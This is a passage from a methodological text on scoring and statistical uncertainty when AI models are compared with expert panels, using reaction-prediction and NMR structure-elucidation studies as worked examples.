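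*Tautomers* are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and a double bond, and that usually interconvert quickly. For example, a solution of 2-hydroxypyridine (Oc1ccccn1) or 2-pyridone (O=c1cccc[nH]1) contains both forms, but they have different canonical SMILES. In one reaction, the first answer from Coley and colleagues' model was a tautomer of the recorded product. It counted as a complete miss because the recorded form wasn't among the model's top ten answers. RDKit can convert tautomers to one standard form, which solves most of these cases. But it uses general rules, so it may also merge two compounds that interconvert slowly enough for a chemist to isolate each one.

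Ignoring stereochemistry is the most generous of these choices. *Stereoisomers* have the same atoms and bonds but differ in how the atoms are arranged in space. They include *enantiomers*, which are mirror images of each other, and *diastereomers*, which are not. One enantiomer of a drug may work while the other does nothing or causes harm, so a rule that treats them as equal can accept a seriously wrong answer. When Schwaller and colleagues tested their model on reactions from 2017, it got 81.6% right for reactions without stereochemistry and 67.9% for those with it. Reactions with stereochemistry may also be harder in other ways, so stereochemistry may explain only part of the 14-point drop.

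This question doesn't arise for the 80 reactions because their dataset leaves out stereochemistry. If a test includes it, the instructions must tell the chemists to mark it, because many people omit it from a quick sketch and a grader can't tell whether they forgot it or meant that the product is a mixture.

All these decisions are part of c, the step in the top-1 accuracy formula that rewrites a structure before the comparison. The recorded answer and every response have to go through the same c.

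### The half point in the 2017 study

Jin and colleagues reported both strict and relaxed scores for their ten chemists, with the relaxed scores in an appendix figure. Under relaxed scoring, an inexact answer earned half a point if its difference from the recorded product was "small enough to warrant a half-point". The caption doesn't define "small enough", so another group couldn't apply the same rule.

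The paper also doesn't make clear whether the model could earn half points. The caption mentions them only for human answers, and the text gives no relaxed score for the model. Every chemist's score in the appendix corresponds to a whole number of reactions out of 80, as strict scoring requires (45 correct answers give 56.3%, and 53 give 66.3%). The model's score of 69.1% doesn't settle the question, because it isn't possible with or without half points. A score of 55 out of 80 is 68.8%, and 55.5 is 69.4%. The figure may be an average over several versions of the model or a misprint.

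The half points didn't affect the main comparison, which uses the chemists' strict scores. But if only the chemists could earn half points, the relaxed comparison in the figure is biased in their favour.

Two examples from Coley and colleagues of mistakes by the group's later model show what a half point might reward. In one, the model attached an isopropyl group to one nitrogen atom of an indazole ring, while in the recorded product it is on the neighbouring nitrogen. In the other, the model added one alkyl group where the record has two. Both predictions differ only slightly in structure from the recorded products. The second is an intermediate on the way to the recorded product, so the predicted chemistry was at least right. The first is a different compound, and a longer reaction would not normally turn it into the right one. A chemist who needs the recorded product for a drug trial would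 probably give the first answer no credit.

### How half points can reverse a result

Suppose a chemist and a model answer the same 80 items, and a near miss earns half a point.

| | Exact answers | Near misses | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 45 | 14 | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| Model | 50 | 3 | 62.5% | 64.4% |

The model leads by six points under strict scoring, but the chemist leads by 0.6 points under relaxed scoring. If half points were available only to the chemist, that lead would grow to 2.5 points.

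The result also depends on the value of a near miss. If it earns w points, the chemist has 45 + 14w and the model has 50 + 3w. These are equal when

$$w = \frac{50-45}{14-3} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

The chemist wins if a near miss earns 0.5 points, but the model wins if it earns 0.4. There is no obvious chemical reason to prefer either value. The result is just as sensitive to the grader's decisions. At 0.5 points, the two tie if the grader accepts 13 of the chemist's near misses instead of 14, and the model wins if the grader accepts 12.

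Strict scoring measures how often each side names the right compound, which matters most to someone who is about to order materials. Relaxed scoring comes closer to measuring whether each side understands the type of reaction. Researchers can reasonably use either as the main score, but they have to choose before anyone knows which side the choice favours.

### Credit for ranked answers

Top-k accuracy is also a relaxed rule, because it gives full credit for a right answer anywhere in the first k answers. On the full test set, the Molecular Transformer's accuracy rises from 88.6% for its first answer to 92.4% for the first two and 94.2% for the first five. On the 80 reactions, it rises from 87.5% for the first answer to 92.5% for the first two.

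This rule rewards a predictor for listing alternatives without choosing between them. If a group could attach at either of two positions, anyone who lists both products gets top-2 credit, even with no idea which one forms. Coley and colleagues show fourteen mistakes in reaction prediction where the model ranked the recorded product second. Several, including the indazole, involve a choice between two positions in a molecule.

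Top-k accuracy suits a model that will give a chemist a short list to check. But comparing a model's top-5 accuracy with the score of a chemist who draws only one product gives the model four extra guesses.

The *mean reciprocal rank*, which Jin and colleagues use for part of their analysis, gives less credit for right answers that are ranked lower. A right answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3 and so on. If only the first two answers count, the Molecular Transformer scores (70 + 4 × 1/2) / 80 = 90% on the 80 reactions. But this measure doesn't distinguish a wrong first answer that was a sensible alternative from one that was chemical nonsense. Sabanza Gil and colleagues similarly consider top-k accuracy too restricted to be the only measure of a reaction model.

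### Similarity scores

Researchers often measure how close a wrong molecule is to the right one by *Tanimoto similarity*. Software first breaks each molecule into a set of small structural features, called its fingerprint. If A and B are the two sets, then

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of features the molecules share divided by the number that appear in either.

For a worked example, take a simple fingerprint that lists each distinct kind of atom together with its direct neighbours. 4-Chlorotoluene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a chlorine atom and a methyl group at opposite ends, and it has five such features:

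- the chlorine atom
- the methyl group
- the ring carbon that holds the chlorine
- the ring carbon that holds the methyl group
- a ring carbon with one hydrogen-bearing neighbour and one neighbour that holds a group

In 3-chlorotoluene, the chlorine is one position closer to the methyl group. This molecule has the same five features and two more: a ring carbon between the two that hold groups, and another between two carbons that hold hydrogen. The similarity is therefore 5/7, or 0.71, even though the chlorine is in the wrong place.

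This kind of error lowers the similarity score even less in larger molecules, because it changes only the features near it. If two drug-sized molecules have 60 features each and share 56, their similarity is 56/64, or 0.88.

A wrong answer can even have a similarity score of 1.00. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) shows such cases among the near misses of an AI agent that identifies molecules from their spectra. The paper uses Morgan fingerprints, a standard type that describes each atom's surroundings out to a chosen number of bonds, here two. In their usual form, these fingerprints omit stereochemistry. They also record which features are present but not how many times, so decane and icosane, chains of ten and twenty carbon atoms, have a similarity of 1.00.

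Bad answers can still score well above zero on similarity. Jin and colleagues found that, on average, only 5.5% of the reactant molecules takes a direct part in a reaction, so a predictor that copied the largest reactant would often get a high similarity score without predicting any reaction. *ChemAmp* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, named the exact product for 1% of test reactions. Its average similarity was 0.33 with Morgan fingerprints and 0.54 with MACCS, a fixed checklist of common features, a difference of 0.21 due solely to the choice of fingerprint.

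In the same results, exact matches and similarity scores rank two models in opposite orders. Mol-Instruction, a language model adapted to chemistry, got 5% of the products exactly right, more than GPT-4o, but its similarity scores were lower than GPT-4o's with all three fingerprints. The treatment of invalid answers may explain this. Only 81% of GPT-4o's answers were valid molecules, compared with all of Mol-Instruction's. If the averages cover only valid molecules, counting invalid answers as zero would reduce GPT-4o's Morgan score to 0.27, almost the same as Mol-Instruction's 0.26, and would reduce its MACCS score below Mol-Instruction's.

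Average similarity is also easy to misread as the percentage of exact answers. In *Neural networks for the prediction organic chemistry reactions* (2016), an algorithm predicted 8 of 15 products correctly, and its average similarity was 0.793. If the eight correct products each scored 1, the seven wrong ones averaged about 0.56. Results are clearer when a report gives the percentage of exact answers and the similarity of the wrong ones separately.

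### Tolerance bands for numbers

The usual lenient way to score numerical answers is to accept any answer within a set distance of the true value, such as the one log unit (a factor of ten) in the solubility survey. If solubilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 log units, someone who gives the average for every molecule will be scored as correct about 42% of the time.

A band also ignores the size of an error, except for whether it falls inside or outside the band. For example, one predictor might always be wrong by 0.9 log units, while another is exactly right half the time and wrong by 3 units otherwise. The first scores 100% with a band of one unit and zero with a band of half a unit, while the second scores 50% with either.

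The width of the band in which a near miss counts as correct should depend on how the answer will be used or on the measurement error, which is about 0.6 or 0.7 log units for solubility. A band narrower than the measurement error would partly reward luck, because the recorded value may be wrong by more than the band allows. Researchers should also report the typical size of the prediction error, which doesn't depend on the band's width.

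### Rubrics and graders

Written answers, such as explanations or experimental plans, usually need a *rubric*, a list of points that an answer should contain with marks for each. The main danger is that an answer can collect marks for the easy parts and miss the one that matters. For example, a rubric for a reaction might give one mark each for identifying the molecules that react, the type of reaction, the position and the stereochemistry. An answer that gets only the position wrong would score 75%, although it names the wrong compound. The rubric could instead give no marks unless the position is correct. It should also deduct marks for false statements, because otherwise someone who lists every possible outcome will do well.

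Human graders can judge whether an unexpected answer makes sense, but they get tired, and their standards drift. They may also grade a colleague more leniently than a machine. A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it may favour long, fluent answers or accept a mistake that it would make itself. Both biases would raise another language model's scores more than those of a chemist who writes terse notes.

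A grader's errors distort the comparison between experts and model most when the grader makes more errors on one group's answers than on the other's. Suppose the experts and the model each get half the items right. If the grader wrongly accepts 10% of the model's wrong answers and 2% of the experts', the model scores 55% and the experts 51%. Chemists should therefore re-mark a sample of answers from each group, and the study should report the grader's error rate for each.

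Having two people grade the same answers shows how much a score depends on judgement. Suppose a panel gives 40 inexact answers. Both graders accept 8 as near misses and reject 24. They disagree on the other 8, of which each grader accepts four. They agree on 80% of the answers, but two graders who each accepted 12 of the 40 at random would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

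$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The graders are doing much better than chance, but they understand the rule differently. They should discuss practice examples and make the rule's wording more precise before they mark the real answers.

This calculation should exclude exact matches. If the same graders also marked 60 exact answers, on which nobody could disagree, their raw agreement would rise to 92% even though their judgment of near misses had not improved.

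### Students, a model and sixteen molecules

In a real comparison of chemists with a model, the ranking depended on how many answers counted. Alberts, Hartramp and Laino (2025), in *Automated Structure Elucidation at Human-Level Accuracy via a Multimodal Multitask Language Model*, tested whether a model could identify molecules from their spectra as well as people can. They measured 16 commercially available compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows the surroundings of a molecule's hydrogen and carbon atoms, and by infrared spectroscopy, which shows its types of bonds. Three chemists and the model received these spectra and each compound's molecular formula. Alberts and colleagues call the three "PhD-level chemists", but they were probably graduate students, as Espejo Morales and colleagues, whose team includes Alberts, describe them.

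The students and the model could each propose up to five structures per compound. A student's top-1 score counts only the first structure, the top-2 score counts either of the first two, and the top-5 score counts any of them. The students typically needed ten minutes or more per compound, and the model took less than a second.

Espejo Morales and colleagues later reused these compounds to test their own agent. They found that one sample had degraded and no longer matched its spectra, so they dropped it and rescaled the earlier scores.

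| | Compounds | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, original | 16 | 62.5% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Model, original | 16 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| Students, rescaled | 15 | 66.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Model, rescaled | 15 | 69.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Agent (with Kimi K2.6) | 15 | 71.1% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

The model and the agent are ahead of the students on first answers but behind them when second answers also count. The students made 48 first attempts, three for each of the 16 compounds, and 30 were right. Their second answers were right for 7 of the 18 misses, and their third to fifth answers for only one more. They seem often to have narrowed a compound down to two candidates and put the wrong one first. If they usually stopped after one or two structures, their top-5 score understates what they could have done with five.

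None of these gaps is large. On the original 16 compounds, the model leads by 0.4 of a compound on first answers, and the students lead by 0.7 of a compound at top-2. The paper's conclusion that the model performs about as well as the chemists holds under either scoring rule, but with so few compounds the test could have missed a substantial difference.

The agent's 71.1% is the best result from three language models that Espejo Morales and colleagues tried in the same system. With GPT-5.4, the agent scored 66.7%, the same as the students, and with a smaller Qwen model it scored 35.6%. However, the agent had only the NMR spectra and the formula, while the students also had the infrared spectra.

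### What rescaling assumes

Espejo Morales and colleagues reasonably dropped a sample that didn't match its spectra, and they dropped it for everyone. But they appear to have multiplied each old score by 16/15, which is correct only if nobody had identified the degraded sample. That is plausible, since the spectra no longer fitted the molecule, but not certain. The original model's score is an average over five trained versions. If all five had identified the sample and none of the students had, the model's correct top-1 score would be 62.7%, below the students' 66.7%. The safe method is to recount the individual answers without the sample.

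The rescaled table also gives the wrong spread for the students' top-1 score. It prints 3.06 points, which is the model's spread. The students' original spread was 5.10 points, which fits individual scores of 9, 10 and 11 compounds out of 16, so the table understates how much the students' scores varied.

### The dispute over stereochemistry

Researchers disagree about whether a structure with the right bonds but the wrong stereochemistry should count as correct. Enantiomers have identical NMR spectra in an ordinary solvent, so a chemist or model can only guess between them, and a strict rule penalises wrong guesses. Removing all stereochemistry before the comparison avoids this, but it also gives credit for the wrong diastereomer, which NMR can often rule out.

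Espejo Morales and colleagues give no credit for an answer that gets any stereochemistry wrong. They point out that chemists can distinguish enantiomers by NMR if they use a chiral solvent, but this is a weak argument for their rule on these compounds, because Alberts and colleagues recorded the spectra in ordinary deuterated chloroform. The team behind another system, ChefNMR, removes stereochemistry altogether. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NMR-Solver*, count it on a set of simulated spectra and ignore it on spectra from published papers, to make comparison with earlier work easier.

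The best rule is probably to ignore only differences that the spectra can't reveal. A grader would then accept either enantiomer but reject the wrong diastereomer where the spectra distinguish it from the correct one.

The choice matters for only two of the 16 compounds, because the others have no stereochemistry to get wrong. Propylene carbonate exists as two enantiomers. 2-Ethoxycinnamic acid has a double bond with two possible arrangements, and its NMR spectrum shows which one is present. On a test of 15 compounds, each is worth 6.7 points, more than the agent's 4.4-point lead over the students on first answers. The methods section of Alberts and colleagues' paper gives no rule for stereochemistry, so the students' and the agent's answers may have been scored under different rules.

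Other comparisons also leave out their scoring rules. *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, a post by a developer of a system called SECS, describes a contest on 20 molecules between SECS, three doctoral students and three NMR experts. SECS outperformed one of the experts. The post doesn't explain how near misses were scored. Each molecule was worth five points, so scoring one or two answers differently might have changed that result.

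### A scoring protocol

1. **Write the rule before anyone sees an answer.** It should cover salts, charges, tautomers and stereochemistry, the number of attempts, the value of a near miss, and blank or unreadable answers. A few worked examples from practice items will show graders where the limits are. "One group at the wrong position earns nothing" is a usable rule, whereas "small differences earn half a point" is not.
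2. **Let software find the exact matches.** It should convert and compare the experts' answers and the model's in the same way. Graders then need to see only the inexact ones.
3. **Hide who gave each answer.** The same program should redraw every structure, since a hand sketch would reveal a human source. The answers for each item should appear in random order, with the experts' and the model's mixed together. If several people and the model gave the same wrong answer, the graders should see it once, so that everyone who gave it gets the same mark.
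4. **Use two graders and report their agreement.** They should work separately and have no stake in the model or the panel. A third person can settle disagreements, also without knowing the source. The report should give κ for the inexact answers and say how much the final scores would change if either grader's marks stood alone.
5. **Apply one rule to both sides.** If a chemist can earn half a point for a near miss, so can the model. If the model's second answer counts, the chemists need the chance to give one.
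6. **Publish the strict and relaxed scores together.** The study plan says which is the main one. Publishing the individual answers as well lets others apply a different rule, or recount the scores if a sample later turns out to be faulty.

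## Measuring uncertainty with a small panel

In the study by Jin and colleagues, ten chemists averaged 48.2% on 80 reactions and the model scored 69.1%. Both scores would probably have been different with ten other chemists and 80 other reactions. An interval around each score shows how much it might have changed. Researchers often compute an interval that covers only one source of chance, which makes a small study look more precise than it is.

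### Experts, items and everything else

Chance affects a panel's score in three ways. The organisers might have recruited stronger or weaker experts, or drawn easier or harder items. An expert may also do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular item. For example, a weak chemist might have run that reaction last month, or a strong one might have misread the drawing.

The usual statistical model adds these up. Expert j's result on item i is the overall average plus an effect of the expert, an effect of the item and a remainder:

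$$x_{ij} = \mu + \text{expert}_j + \text{item}_i + \text{rest}_{ij}$$

If the effects are independent and J experts all answer the same N items, the variance of the panel's mean score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{expert}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NJ}$$

An expert's skill affects all of their answers, and an item's difficulty affects everyone who answers it. Differences in skill therefore average out only with more experts, and differences in difficulty only with more items. The remaining variation is independent from one answer to the next, so its effect on the average shrinks as the total number of answers grows.

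Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points between experts, 30 between items and 38 for the remaining variation. If ten experts each answer the same 80 items, the variance of their mean score is 100/10 + 900/80 + 1,444/800, or 10 + 11.25 + 1.8, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. Treating the 800 answers as independent would give 1.7 points, little more than a third of the correct figure.

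Some claims don't need all three terms:

| What the claim is about | Terms that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These ten experts, on items of this kind | item and rest | 3.6 points |
| Experts of this kind, on these 80 items | expert and rest | 3.4 points |
| Experts of this kind, on items of this kind | all three | 4.8 points |

A claim such as "the model predicts reactions better than chemists do" needs all three, because readers will apply it to other chemists and other reactions. A claim about how these ten people did on these 80 reactions only reports the observed score, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the same people would have answered differently on another day.

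These three spreads are roughly realistic for the reaction study. For right-or-wrong answers with average accuracy p, the three variances must add up to about p(1 − p). Here they add up to 2,444 in squared points, which fits an average accuracy of about 57%. The spread between experts comes from the eight organic chemists, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Part of that is the remainder, which analysts can subtract:

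$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{expert}} = s^2_{\text{scores}} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N} = 10.7^2 - \frac{38^2}{80} \approx 9.8^2$$

The 30 points between items is an assumption, because the paper's tables give no results for individual reactions. Anyone with the full table of right and wrong answers can estimate it from the share of experts who got each item right.

### Intervals for the chemists and the model

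The simplest interval for a panel uses only its members' scores. If their standard deviation is s, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$\bar{s} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{J}}$$

The multiplier t is larger than the usual 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from a few scores is uncertain. For ten people t is 2.26, for four it is 3.18 and for three it is 4.30.

The ten chemists had a mean of 48.2% and a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The standard error is 17.4/√10, or 5.5 points, and the interval runs from about 36% to 61%. For the eight organic chemists alone, the mean is 55.0%, the standard error is 3.8 points and the interval runs from about 46% to 64%.

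The panel of eight has a narrower interval than the larger panel because its members are more alike. Its interval is probably also more useful, since the wider one describes an odd population in which one "chemist" in five is a chemical engineering student.

For the model, the standard error comes from the number of items:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.691 \times 0.309}{80}} \approx 0.052$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about ten points either way, or 59% to 79%.

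The chemists' interval and the model's account for different sources of random variation. The chemists' interval of 36% to 61% reflects differences between chemists but not the choice of items. All ten chemists answered the same 80 reactions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores without making them differ more. If the spread between items is 30 points, including it raises the standard error from 5.5 to 6.4 and widens the interval to about 35% to 62%. The model's interval accounts for the choice of items but treats the model as fixed. Training the same network again from a different random starting point could give a somewhat different score.

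Both intervals also assume random sampling. This is reasonable for the items, which were drawn at random within each rarity group, although the intervals then describe an equal mix of common and rare reactions. The chemists were volunteers, apparently all from MIT, and no formula can estimate how much they differ from chemists elsewhere. The intervals also assume the recorded answers are correct.

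### What one chemist can change

Leaving out one expert at a time is a quick way to see how much a result depends on a single person. Without expert j, the mean shifts by

$$\frac{\bar{s}-s_j}{J-1}$$

Removing the lowest scorer, at 16.3%, raises the chemists' mean to 51.7% and reduces the model's lead from 21 points to 17. Removing the highest scorer, at 66.3%, lowers the mean to 46.1% and increases the lead to 23 points. In a panel of four, removing one person as far from the mean as the lowest scorer would shift the mean by nearly 11 points.

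The paper's main table appears to misprint one chemist's score as 72.0% instead of 40.0%. This error would raise the panel's mean by only 3.2 points, but it would also put that chemist ahead of the model. A single score can affect a claim about the best expert much more than a claim about the average.

A result can still be uncertain even if it holds up when each rater is left out in turn. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists. The AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points on the rating scale whichever rater the analysis left out, so no single rater produced it. This narrow range understates the uncertainty, because any two of these subsets share two of their three raters and are bound to give similar results. The AI's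 lead ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points across individual raters, and a rough calculation from these figures gives an interval for raters in general that is more than four times as wide as the leave-one-out range.

### Comparing a model and an expert item by item

The chemists' interval ends at 61% and the model's begins at 59%, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. Instead of checking for overlap, it is better to compute an interval for the difference itself, pairing the scores by item because the chemists and the model answered the same items.

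In a *paired comparison*, the analyst looks at each item and notes who got it right. Suppose a model and one expert answer 80 items as follows:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 35 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 15 |

The model scores 53 out of 80 and the expert 47, a lead of 7.5 percentage points. On 50 items both were right or both were wrong, so the lead comes entirely from the other 30, of which the model got 18 right and the expert 12.

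If the two were equally good, each of those 30 items would be as likely to go one way as the other. The question is then how often 30 coin flips come out at least as uneven as 18 to 12. The answer is about 36% of the time (p = 0.36), so the lead could easily be luck. Statisticians know this as the exact form of McNemar's test. The standard error of the lead is

$$\frac{1}{80}\sqrt{18+12-\frac{(18-12)^2}{80}} \approx 0.068$$

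or 6.8 points, which gives an interval from about −6 to +21 points. Had the analyst ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 7.6.

The same lead is more convincing when the model and the expert disagree on fewer items. If the model alone had been right on eight items and the expert alone on two, the lead would still be 7.5 points, but p would be 0.11. If the model alone had been right on six and the expert alone on none, p would be 0.03. With 30 disagreements, the model would have to be right on 21 of them, a lead of 15 points, for p to fall below 0.05.

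Readers can sometimes draw a conclusion without the item-by-item answers. In 2017 the model beat the best chemist by about two reactions. Even if the chemist never got a reaction right that the model missed, the model would lead by only two to zero on the reactions where their results differed, and p would be 0.5. So the study can't show that the model was better than the best chemist.

The Molecular Transformer's lead over the best chemist in the second study is stronger. The model got 70 of the 80 reactions right and the chemist got about 61, a lead of nine. If the chemist also missed all ten reactions that the model missed, the reactions that only one of them got right split nine to zero in the model's favor, and p is 0.004. If the chemist got all ten right, the split is 19 to 10 and p is 0.14. p is below 0.05 if the chemist got no more than four of the ten. That seems plausible, since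 a reaction the model misses is often hard for people too or has a faulty record, but confirming it would require the individual answers. The test also treats the top scorer as if chosen in advance, although the chemist's score probably benefited from luck.

### Why item difficulty largely cancels

Pairing helps because a hard set of items lowers both scores. If the draw includes many obscure reactions, the chemists and the model may each lose five points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Variance from the choice of items cancels out of the difference to the extent that the same items are hard for both.

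How much uncertainty pairing removes depends on the task. If the model and the chemists did badly on entirely different reactions, pairing would not help. Usually some of the same reactions are hard for both, because there are more ways to be wrong about a large molecule with several reactive sites.

Differences in skill between experts don't cancel, because a stronger panel would have raised the human score without changing the model's. A paired test between the model and one chemist therefore supports a conclusion only about that chemist, however many items they answer.

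### Treating both experts and items as samples

Psychologists studying language had the same problem decades ago. Suppose an experimenter shows people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they recognise the nouns faster. Testing more people makes the experimenter surer that people recognise these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but these nouns may be unusually easy. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) credit Clark (1973), who built on work by Coleman, with making this point clear to the field. They add that there are far too many possible words and sentences to list, so any set of test materials has to be a sample. Organic reactions are also too numerous to list, so any set of test reactions is a sample.

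A test that treats only the participants or only the items as a sample can produce too many false positives. In simulations from the 1970s, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found at least ten times as many as there should be in extreme cases. At that rate, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one at least half the time.

Clark's remedy was to combine a test over participants with a test over items. For a difference between two averages, one version of it, called min F′, amounts to adding the squared standard errors:

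$$SE_{\text{lead}} \approx \sqrt{SE_{\text{experts}}^2 + SE_{\text{items}}^2}$$

The standard error over experts comes from the spread of the experts' scores. The standard error over items comes from the difference, on each item, between the model's result (1 or 0) and the share of experts who got it right. It is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of items. Adding the two squared standard errors counts the residual variation twice, so the total is slightly too large. Forster and Dickinson found that this method is very conservative when items differ little or when the effect varies little from person to person.

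The method gives different answers for the 2017 study's whole panel and for its trained chemists. For all ten experts, the standard error over experts is 5.5 points. Calculating the standard error over items requires the individual answers, but under the assumed spreads it is about 6.3 points if the model and the chemists find unrelated reactions hard, and about 4.2 if they find the same ones hard. The total standard error is then between 6.9 and 8.4 points, which makes the model's 21-point lead 2.5 to 3.0 standard errors. Luck in the choice of people and reactions is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

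The model's lead over the eight organic chemists is 14 points, or 1.9 to 2.5 standard errors. The model probably outperformed chemists of this kind on this mix of reactions, but the study was barely large enough to show it.

Radiologists use a similar method, *multi-reader multi-case analysis*, when several doctors read the same images and the result should hold for other doctors and patients. The method can also handle scores that aren't simple averages over items. In one version, the analyst leaves out one case at a time, recomputes each doctor's score, and uses the change to measure that case's contribution. The same approach would work for the root mean squared error in the solubility survey.

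In a typical study of software that helps doctors read images, each doctor reads the images both with and without the software, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel, as do differences between cases. When doctors are compared with a model working alone, the differences between doctors don't cancel, because no doctor is on both sides of the comparison. That study therefore needs more doctors than one that tests the same software as an aid.

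### Resampling experts and items

*Resampling*, or bootstrapping, replaces most of these formulas with computing time. The analyst builds thousands of imaginary studies from the real one and looks at how much the result varies:

1. Draw J experts at random from the panel, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw N items the same way. If the test has strata, draw the original number from each.
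3. Collect the chosen experts' answers to the chosen items, along with the model's answers to those items.
4. Compute the human score, the model's score and the difference.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Each imaginary study uses the same items for both sides, so the comparison stays paired. The method also works for a majority vote or the best member's score, which have no simple formula. It works less well for the best score, because an imaginary panel can never include anyone better than the real panel's best member. With the spreads from the worked example, resampling ten experts and 80 items would give a standard error of about 5.0 points on average, close to the correct 4.8.

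Step 1 has to keep each person's answers together. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separating them. They simulated comparisons between a good model and a deliberately worsened one, using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, p was 0.045 when they resampled whole people and 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. In a second dataset, groups of people had labelled social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

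These raters judged conversations and comments, whereas a baseline panel answers questions that have recorded answers, but the reason for the error applies to both. A strict rater is strict on every item, and a weak chemist does poorly on most questions, so a hundred answers from one person carry less information about people in general than a hundred answers from a hundred people.

Resampling is unreliable with three or four experts because it can only reuse the scores of those who took part. With a panel of three, if only the experts are resampled, the chance of drawing the lowest scorer all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest. If experts' true skills follow a symmetric distribution, and the test is long enough to measure them well, this range contains the average of all such experts only 75% of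 the time. With four experts, the range from lowest to highest contains the average 87.5% of the time, and the resampled interval can't be wider than that range. The "95% interval" therefore misses the average much more than 5% of the time.

Pandita and colleagues also cut their 123 raters to five and ran the analysis again. The p-values then resembled those from the dataset of social media comments, and they suggest that the small number of raters in both may be the reason. With so few people, the t interval is safer, although it is very wide. For a panel of three whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it extends about 25 points either side of the mean. Alternatively, the report can print the three scores and limit its claim to those three people.

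### More experts or more items

The variance formula shows what a larger study would gain. These standard errors assume the same spreads as before:

| Experts | Items | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 320 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 160 | 3,200 | 3.3 points |

Doubling the number of experts here would reduce the standard error by about the same small amount as doubling the number of items. The standard error would stay at or above 3.2 points with ten experts, however many items they answered, and at or above 3.4 points with 80 items, however many experts answered them.

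For a fixed total number of answers, the best ratio of items to experts is

$$\frac{N}{J} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{expert}}}$$

which is 9 in this example. With 800 answers to collect, the best design has about nine experts and 85 items, so the design of the reaction study was almost ideal for its size. A more varied panel would change this. If the spread between experts were 17 points, as it roughly was with the two engineering students included, the best design would have about 16 experts and 50 items.

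If ten chemists each answer 40 items from a pool of 160, the standard error of their mean is about 4.4 points. That is lower than the 4.8 points from having all ten answer the same 80 items, and it requires half as many answers.

Adding items usually reduces the uncertainty in a model's lead over a panel more than adding experts does. Differences in item difficulty largely cancel in the comparison, but the variation in the model's own hits and misses averages out only over items. If the model's results vary as much as a chemist's and the same items are hard for both, the standard error of the lead is 5.5 points with ten experts and 80 items. Doubling the number of experts reduces it to 4.9 points, while doubling the number of items reduces it to 4.5.

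Medical studies have tended to use many test items but very few experts. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images. The median study had four experts, and the middle half had between two and nine. The median test set had 337 cases. Only 14 studies reported a sample size calculation.

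With the spreads used here, four experts and 337 items give a standard error of 5.4 points. Ten experts and 80 items give a smaller error and take only 800 answers instead of 1,348. Almost nine-tenths of the variance in the four-expert design comes from having so few experts. The spreads in radiology or dermatology may differ, but they would have to differ a lot for four doctors to support a claim about doctors in general.

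Panels may have grown since then. A newer review of cancer studies, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, reports an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range from 1 to 109. The median could still be much closer to four, because a few very large panels raise the average.

### What Google's advice on raters covers

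In *Building better AI benchmarks* (March 2026), Google researchers Korn and Welty give advice on how to divide a budget between the number of items and the number of people who rate each one. They recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters, often over ten per item, for capturing the range of opinion. They say that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the split suits the measure. People could easily misapply this advice to expert baselines, which involve a similar choice.

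The advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). One compared a good model with a slightly worse one on data resembling ratings of toxic comments, using a total of 2,500 ratings. The better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25 items, presumably because the models often tied on so few items.

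In these simulations, the raters supply the answer key and aren't tested against it. The simulations also treat each rating as coming from a new person, so they omit the expert term in the variance formula. Someone who followed the advice literally might have a single chemist answer 800 reactions, which would measure that chemist's performance very precisely but provide almost no information about other chemists.

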